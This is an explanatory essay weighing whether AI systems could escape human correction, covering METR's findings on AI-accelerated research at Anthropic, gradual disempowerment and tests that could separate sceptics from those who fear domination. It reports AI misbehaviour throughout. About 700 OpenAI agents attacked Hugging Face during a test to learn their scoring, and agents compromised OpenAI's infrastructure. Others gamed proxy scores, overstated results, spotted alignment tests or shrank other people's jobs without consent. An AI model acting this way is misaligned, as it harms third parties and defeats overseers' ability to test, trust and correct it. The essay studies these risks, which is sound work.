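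In their own study, Kirgis and colleagues left almost the whole project to an AI agent. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

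The agents completed all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half the AI budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. This suggests that recognising bad research is no longer AI's main difficulty, at least when a second system does the reviewing.

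The study used a very small sample of two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the leading sceptics, also helped run the study. However, a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software reproduced nearly all the same failures, and the researchers released the reviews so that other experts could check them. The result may soon be out of date, because Anthropic already has newer models than Opus 4.8.

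### Why checkable tasks look so much better

When a computer can check the answer, an agent can try a thousand variations and keep the best one. Developers can also train a model on such tasks, because each attempt gets a score automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list several successes of this kind, including agents that beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. In another project, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modified their own code and the system kept the versions that did well on programming tests. This is close to literal self-improvement, but people wrote the tests, and parts of the search process never changed.

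There is no such score for choosing a worthwhile question or realising that a whole approach has failed. Even a good automatic check can leave out much of what people want. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, found that the people in charge of software projects would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. (METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models.)

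This is why Kapoor and colleagues say that their model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of recursive self-improvement. If open-ended judgement is the limiting stage, rapid gains on checkable tasks will eventually stop making research faster. I find this plausible for science in general but less so for AI development, where much of the work can be scored. A company can measure whether a model trains faster, runs more cheaply or passes more tests, and it might make a lot of progress by improving those numbers without any original ideas.

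AI systems that help to build their successors could make them faster but less trustworthy. Speed is much easier to score than trustworthiness, and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimising an incomplete score too far sacrifices whatever it leaves out.

### Whether AI development has sped up

Overall progress is a better test than performance on any single task, because every bottleneck affects it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure it. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment,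 but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

The main measure was an index that combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

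*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But the figure applies to well-specified tasks, so it has the same weakness as the other tests with checkable answers. It also comes from one company without a controlled experiment, so nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI help.

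Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR says that it relied on the redacted material but that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so METR may not be implying, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the full case is stronger than the public one. Mowshowitz's argument about unreleased models is stronger. He notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models make the acceleration much clearer. Outsiders may therefore notice an acceleration only some time after it begins.

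### What a doubling would imply

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be making the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. Cotra's range for this speed-up is two to three times.

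Better methods in turn require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance, output grows with the square root of each. To triple output with the same computing power, researchers must therefore do nine times as much work. The first step's range of two to three times the output thus requires four to nine times the work.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need even more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

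The squaring in the second step makes the answer very sensitive to METR's original figure. If Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps would imply that researchers were getting just over three times as much done. With a factor of 1.1, they would be getting only 1.44 times as much done. Self-reports are weak support, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

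Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on a race between two rates. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but each improvement also takes more work than the last:

| Model | Months to develop if each needs 1.3 times the work of the last | Months to develop if each needs 1.8 times the work |
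|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| Third | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| Fourth | 7.8 | 20.7 |
| Fifth | 6.8 | 24.9 |

In both columns, AI helps to build its successor by the same amount each time, but an explosion happens only in the first. So evidence that AI is speeding up research does not settle whether the process will run away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours the first column, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic redacted.

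### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Faster research would be less of a concern if people could reliably control the AI systems doing it. In 2023 the evidence of AI systems escaping control was mostly theoretical. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit targets, repeatedly catching fire, because hitting them earned more points than finishing the race. There was less evidence of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in use, and that evidence was sparse and open to interpretation. Hadshar found no public examples of *misaligned power-seeking*, in which an AI with the wrong goals tries to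 gain power.

Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". All six researchers interviewed for the review worked on existential risk, and several said theoretical arguments mattered much more to them than the behaviour of existing systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI also discovered in July that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

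The attack on Hugging Face looks to me like specification gaming that spread beyond the test, since the agents were trying to find out about their score. It went further than the burning boat because the agents gained access to other people's computers, which is a kind of power. Hadshar's statement that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking is therefore now at least open to dispute. But nobody has shown that the agents sought power for its own sake or tried to keep it.

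### Whether people could stop the work

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. Some of the work resumed under stronger controls, and the rest remained on hold. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and will slow or stop work on any system it cannot make safe enough.

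Sceptics see these as successful corrections, because people noticed a problem, stopped the work, and resumed it with stronger safeguards. People also chose the research priorities throughout, and a leading company interrupted its most valuable work despite commercial pressure. This fits the expectation, central to the view of AI as a normal technology, that people will keep control by limiting and monitoring AI systems.

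Halting work on particular models may not slow AI research much, because researchers can move the computing power to other models. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59% over the following week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total amount of training barely fell.

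METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the danger of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

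If METR is right, safety currently depends on limits to models' abilities that AI research is trying to overcome. METR's assessment of a separate danger, from automated research itself, has already shifted. In May, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low because the model could not do the research, though METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

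Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. In another note, from November, METR reports that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because something about the setting looks fake. This gives some support to the earlier objection to the paperclip errand, that a system could behave well only during the test.

Sceptics can fairly reply that limited capability is a good reason for a risk to be low, and that METR's doubts concern Anthropic's evidence more than any harm its models have done. The halts are also evidence that companies respond when something goes wrong. But most of the halts came after agents had done something they should not have, and none tested whether people could stop a much more capable system.

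| Condition | AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Yes: test scores and graded tasks stand in for useful, trustworthy models |
| Adjustment | Yes: training changes a model's behaviour to raise its score |
| Feedback | Yes: models write code and run experiments for later models |
| Divergence | Partly: some agents pursued information about their score, and others overstated their results |
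| Resistance to correction | Partly: OpenAI halted some training, but when it restricted one group of models, most of the computing power moved to others |
| Self-improvement | Partly: AI probably speeds up the research, but people still direct it |

Someone also has to decide when to halt. The futures exchange in the Flash Crash could stop trading automatically because it could measure prices from one second to the next. Anthropic has a written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought it had already done so. Estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so both positions are defensible.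 Measuring it may not get easier, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Any such rule that depends on the speed of progress will need a better measure than the companies or METR have so far.

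## What happens when machines replace the people inside institutions

People could also lose control to AI systems that never improve themselves and always do as they are told. Every institution described so far needed people, who could quit, strike, shop elsewhere or vote for someone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this need, and that people could then lose much of their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

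The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an earlier account of this kind in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, warning that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Christiano also expected training to produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, much as competition does in an economy. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might be unable to correct such a system because an institution that no longer needed them would have less reason to respond to them.

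### The six premises

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
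5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. Enough of these losses would leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently. In the worst case they could not meet their basic needs.

The first premise describes a general tendency, so a scandal such as Robodebt doesn't necessarily disprove it. The second is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that people overlook the influence they have simply by being needed, because nobody has ever seen a society without that influence.

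Some early evidence supports the fourth premise. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Although developers train each model to behave ethically, the teams behaved less ethically than the single agents. However, the comparison was only between two uses of AI, so it cannot show that a human team would have behaved better.

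### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will be able to do the new tasks too. Wages would then stop being people's main source of income, and strikes would no longer put pressure on employers.

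Competition would push firms in this direction even if their managers disliked it, because a firm that checked every AI decision would be slower than its rivals. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would increase the need to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have less and less influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

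Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, passed on and consumed much of the world's culture. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, presumably because they found Sydney interesting, so the case gives only a hint of what culture would be like without people.

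States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on guards who could refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. AI could supply the revenue, do the paperwork and watch the streets, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse.

### A state that lives on automated firms

To illustrate how the tax link might work with invented figures, suppose a state raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A mass strike would halve that 80, costing the state 40. If the strikers want a reform that costs 20, the government saves money by agreeing. Now suppose automation raises revenue to 150, with 120 coming from automated firms and only 30 from people. The same strike costs the state 15, so refusing the reform is cheaper. The country is richer and its constitution is unchanged, but the strikers have lost most of their bargaining power.

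The loss could then spread. If wages fall, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Automated firms could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to promote laws and attitudes that favour more automation. If the state were given more power over culture to protect people from manipulation, it would also gain more influence over what voters believe.

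Ministers may grant a reform because they think it is right or because they fear the next election, as well as to protect tax revenue. States that live on oil, which political scientists call *rentier states*, offer a partial test of how much the money matters. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government grows more independent of its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy that levies no income tax on wages, fits the pattern.

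Other oil producers have been democracies for decades. Norway was a well-established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. Timor-Leste is harder to reconcile with the argument because it became independent only in 2002. Petroleum money has funded most of its public spending, yet it has changed governments through elections several times. Venezuela relied on oil and held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 before its democracy broke down. A state can evidently stay democratic for a long time without depending mainly on its citizens' taxes, especially if it had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived.

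But oil removes only one of the ties between a state and its people. Norway also taxes wages and needs a skilled workforce, and every oil state needs human police and soldiers, even if it hires some from abroad. No country has yet experienced all these ties weakening together.

### Whether markets would restrain AI

Competition might still restrain AI systems if people lose control of companies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, presents a mathematical model of this possibility. In the model, each firm's owners give computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem, that raises a proxy score. The owners know what the agent values but cannot control how it divides the capacity.

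The agent also cares about the firm's profit. It chooses the amount to divert, b, that makes this total as large as possible:

m × profit(A − b) + score(b)

Here A is the firm's total capacity, and m is the fraction of its profit that it can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the agent's score than the one before, so the agent keeps diverting until the next unit would add no more to its score than it would take from expected profit.

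In the simplest version of the model, the restraint works through wages. Suppose agents across the software industry divert more of their capacity to gaming tests. Engineers then have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer engineers at the current wage. Since the number of engineers is fixed, wages fall until firms employ them all. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

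This restraint can fail because diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm, such as a much worse version of the attack on Hugging Face. The disaster destroys income but leaves the agents' scores untouched. If agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, they expect their own firm to keep less of its profit, so the score becomes relatively more attractive and they divert more too. In one of Pinter's examples, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, the same economy can settle at any of three levels of diversion. The other columns follow from the model's formulas:

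| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in what agents expect pushes the economy towards one of the others. The amplifying loop disappears if a disaster reduces the agents' scores by the same proportion as their firms' income.

Pinter looked for realistic values by asking four AI models for twelve sets of estimates. All twelve central estimates gave a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and a disaster risk of at most 1.3%. This is weak reassurance, because the estimates were AI models' guesses about AI misbehaviour and low diversion was largely an input. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied disaster risks of about 68% and 83%.

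In a variation of the model that bears directly on gradual disempowerment, Pinter reduced the share of tasks that still needed workers from 65% to 55% while keeping AI capacity fixed. Output rose by about 5%, and diversion fell from 11.4% to 6.6% because useful AI work had become more rewarding. But wages fell by about 11%. The AI served the firms' owners better while workers earned less, so market discipline can work well and still allow the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The model is of limited use beyond this point, because people own every firm in it and human wages provide much of the restraint.

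### One shared agent or one each

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might keep their influence by having AI delegates represent them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a small version of this arrangement. It compared one agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person, in 77 simulated scenarios. The agents in a team could message each other. The groups shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing code, a clinic's calendar, or a meal order or booking.

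The separate agents did worse in all four settings. These are the results for two of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: shared agent | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: shared agent | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
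| Clinic (urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a special request about a group order or booking, and the shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The failures had several causes. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. In the group orders, the agent placing the order was nearly always sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it acted before the message arrived.

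Many of these problems were fixable. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, better than the shared agent. When agents had to read their messages before ordering, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can count on such rules, or on a team leader, where people's agents meet by chance.

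The study involved no real users and measured how well shared tasks went, not who holds power. It does show that institutions have a practical reason to prefer one central agent, but whoever controlled that agent would gain the influence that separate delegates were supposed to preserve.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that people who lose their jobs would still have their votes and their property. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but give voters less influence, if ministers relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and even tell them what the law was. On property, they cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations,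 so the example is better evidence of relative loss than of ruin. The comparison with retired people also has a weakness, because the state still needs the workers around them, most of whom expect to retire one day.

Another objection is that obedient AI would leave its owners in charge. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the owners might lose control anyway. In its scenario, a financial firm that adopts AI does well at first, and its rivals copy it. Years later, a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. The board can still overrule the AI, but doing so has become very expensive. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and notes that advanced AI might instead help people solve the problem. Even if the owners did keep control, everyone else might not,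 so the objection is a better answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose power than to the worry that most people would.

Institutions could also require that humans make decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries without such a rule might also grow faster than those with one. Aviation gives some grounds for optimism. Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, although computers do much of the flying. The rule applies to all competing airlines, so obeying it puts none of them at a disadvantage. Governments would need a similar agreement on AI, which military rivals would find much harder to reach.

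Critics can also object that the argument assumes machines will replace nearly everyone. Its premises require only that institutions depend less on people, but its frightening conclusions seem to require nearly full replacement. Partial automation could even strengthen workers. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues' own paper, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. People could use this period of growing bargaining power to write protective rules, though good wages might persuade them that they didn't need any. And if only a few thousand technicians remained essential, a government could pay them well and ignore everyone else.

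In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, as when people form movements, change their minds or reject a technology. The criticism is mostly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, but they explain why resistance might fail without considering how it might succeed. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict, so the future is likely to be more turbulent than a gradual decline, and it may or may not be safer.

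### How much people have handed over so far

Businesses appear to delegate more to AI than individuals do, according to Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's Claude models. In 2025, Claude did the task with little collaboration in 77% of the uses that companies built into their own software, compared with about 50% of uses on the Claude website and app.

The newer data show no clear move towards handing more work to AI. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, collaborative use had risen slightly in both groups. Among individual users, it rose from 52% of conversations in November to 53% in February, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Automated use by businesses fell sharply over the same months, though PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. Anthropic also found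 that the share of occupations in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks had barely changed, at 49%.

These figures come from one company's customers and count tasks. An employee who has Claude write a report, then decides what to do about it, has kept the decision. Handing over judgement is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to look for signs of it in 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for three kinds of risk: that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would let Claude make moral judgements for them, or that they would let it decide how to act on matters involving their values.

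Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reported that the analysis found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. At the rate for distorted beliefs, a million conversations would include about 770 severe cases. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, choose the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending such messages, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

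Among conversations on which users left feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But according to a summary of the research, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, users tended to rate the conversations poorly once they seemed to have acted on the advice. A company that trained its models on immediate approval could therefore encourage behaviour that users later regret, which is also the problem with a feed that learns from clicks.

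Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic when they wrote the study. It measures the potential for harm in single conversations and mostly lacks data on what people did afterwards. This is useful evidence about individuals, but a society could lose control of its institutions while nearly everyone used chatbots sensibly, and the reverse is also possible.

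### Whether the continuity argument needs this premise

The continuity argument does not need gradual disempowerment if its claim is only that institutions chasing narrow scores do serious harm and are slow to correct it. The English hospitals, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal are enough to support that claim.

These cases are not enough to make domination likely. In each one, people eventually forced some correction through courts, inspectors or elections, which they could do because the institutions still depended on them. Anyone who expects the next generation of systems to escape correction has to argue that institutions will stop depending on people, that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow, or both.

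Markets and bureaucracies have always had people inside them, so their history cannot show how they would behave without any. On this point the sceptics are right that the danger is still theoretical. But the long record of successful correction that reassures them also comes entirely from institutions that needed people, so it cannot show whether correction would work without them.

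## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one view than the other. Another scandal over a badly chosen score will do little to settle the dispute, because both views predict it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that self-optimising AI is on course to dominate society and an 80% chance that the sceptics are right. A newspaper then reveals that a feed has been promoting posts its users dislike. If such a discovery had a 90% chance of coming to light under the first view and a 70% chance under the second, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of domination:

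(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 24%

Suppose a government spends a year trying to withdraw a harmful AI system and fails. If the chance of this is 50% under the first view and 5% under the second, the same calculation puts the probability of the first view at 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 71%.

| Evidence | Chance of domination after finding it | Chance after a thorough search that finds nothing |
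|---|---|---|
| Another misleading score | 24% | 8% |
| A failed attempt to withdraw a harmful system | 71% | 12% |

People have already searched for misleading scores and found many, so another example would add little evidence. Finding none would have favoured the sceptics quite strongly.

Ten more scandals of the first kind would raise the 20% to about 76%, but only if they were independent of one another, which they usually are not. Companies design most feeds to attract clicks for the same commercial reasons, so a tenth feed with the same fault adds little new evidence. Journalists also have little reason to write about systems that someone quietly fixed.

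### What both camps predict

In July 2025 researchers from both sides spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*.

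All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every test of ability that the leading companies were then citing. High scores on those tests would therefore fit either view. They also agreed that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. By this they meant AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, including learning new kinds of work, but faster and more cheaply. They expected that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029.

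The predictions diverge after that. According to the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accepted that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This is a clear test, but people would need to have prepared for strong AGI before it arrived.

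The two camps' predictions so far are hard to score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed two years away would take just over three, a delay that hardly refutes the scenario. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its forecast timelines had shortened slightly again by the middle of 2026.

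Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts of what AI would be like in 2026 suggest that accuracy about the technology is a poor guide to accuracy about its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that the predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this second point. The claim that AI will dominate society is also a social prediction, so a forecaster could be right about every new model and still be wrong about domination.

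Tests of whether people can correct AI systems should therefore be more useful than further tests of what the systems can do. Five such tests would give different results under the two views:

| Test | Sceptics expect | People who fear domination expect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the system | Outcomes recover | The harm persists, because the system has changed people or institutions |
| Time the correction | People fix harms before they become permanent | Correction falls further behind as systems get faster |
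| Change the rules | The harm stops | The system finds another way to raise its score |
| Measure the need for people | People keep control even as AI does more of the work | Institutions need people less, and people lose influence |
| Track AI research | Limits outside the laboratory keep change gradual | AI improves itself and overcomes those limits |

### Remove the system

Radiology shows how the first test could work. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers train AI as if the world would not react to it. In one of their scenarios, junior doctors learn to read scans with AI annotations already on them, while senior doctors fall out of practice. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI then learns from those confirmations.

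Suppose doctors at a hospital missed 10% of tumours before they had the software and miss 6% with it (these figures are invented). If the hospital switches the software off and the rate returns to 10%, the software has had no lasting effect on the doctors. If the rate rises to 14%, they have lost skills, and the hospital cannot simply go back to its old way of working.

The best data come from social media, where turning off X's ranking did not move users' opinions back. In the Flash Crash, however, a five-second pause was enough for prices to start recovering. Nobody has removed a feed from a whole country and followed the results for years, and many organisations never recorded how well they worked before they adopted AI. A hospital group could avoid that problem by introducing AI software at randomly chosen sites and suspending it there for one week in every ten, which would also give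 doctors some practice at working without it.

A bad test result would be evidence of domination only if the system was doing harm and the harm continued after people removed the system. Dependence alone is not enough, because people also depend on useful services such as electricity.

### Time the correction

Slow correction is tolerable if the harm takes even longer to become permanent. A useful measure is therefore the time it takes to correct a harm, divided by the time before the harm becomes permanent. If officials need two years to stop a factory leak that would take ten years to ruin a river, the ratio is 0.2. If they need two years to fix a benefits system that makes people lose their homes within six months, the ratio is 4. Any ratio above 1 means that correction comes too late for at least some people.

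Sceptics should expect most ratios to stay below 1. One reason to expect them to rise, given by Trivedi and colleagues, is that companies can change an AI system in days, while laws, skills and customs take weeks, months or years to adjust.

Earlier cases took anywhere from seconds (the Flash Crash) to years (Robodebt) to correct. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. This is good evidence that a company can quickly switch off a model running on its own computers when a government insists. It is weaker evidence about how quickly problems are corrected in general, because getting anyone in authority to insist is usually the slow part.

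Researchers would have to agree on when to start measuring how long a correction takes. Robodebt took about five years to correct measured from the government lawyers' first warning, but about three measured from when public criticism became widespread. Researchers would also need a register of every credible warning, including those officials dealt with in a week, because a list of famous scandals contains mostly slow corrections.

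### Change the rules

If a harmful system is just a faulty procedure, it will stay fixed once someone rewrites the procedure. But a system that optimises a score may respond to a new rule by finding another way to raise the score.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises this difference by defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences and it could learn about the change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price.

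In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is in the right-hand square and a 10% chance that it is in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it was not heading for. Its chance of getting the cheese is:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

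If there is food on the right, a hungry mouse will head right, and so will a clockwork mouse that always turns right. Someone who only watched could not tell them apart. But if the floor were so slippery that three quarters of the time a mouse ended up on the opposite side from the one it headed for, heading left would be the better way to reach the food. Once the hungry mouse had learned about the ice, it would head left, while the clockwork mouse would keep heading right.

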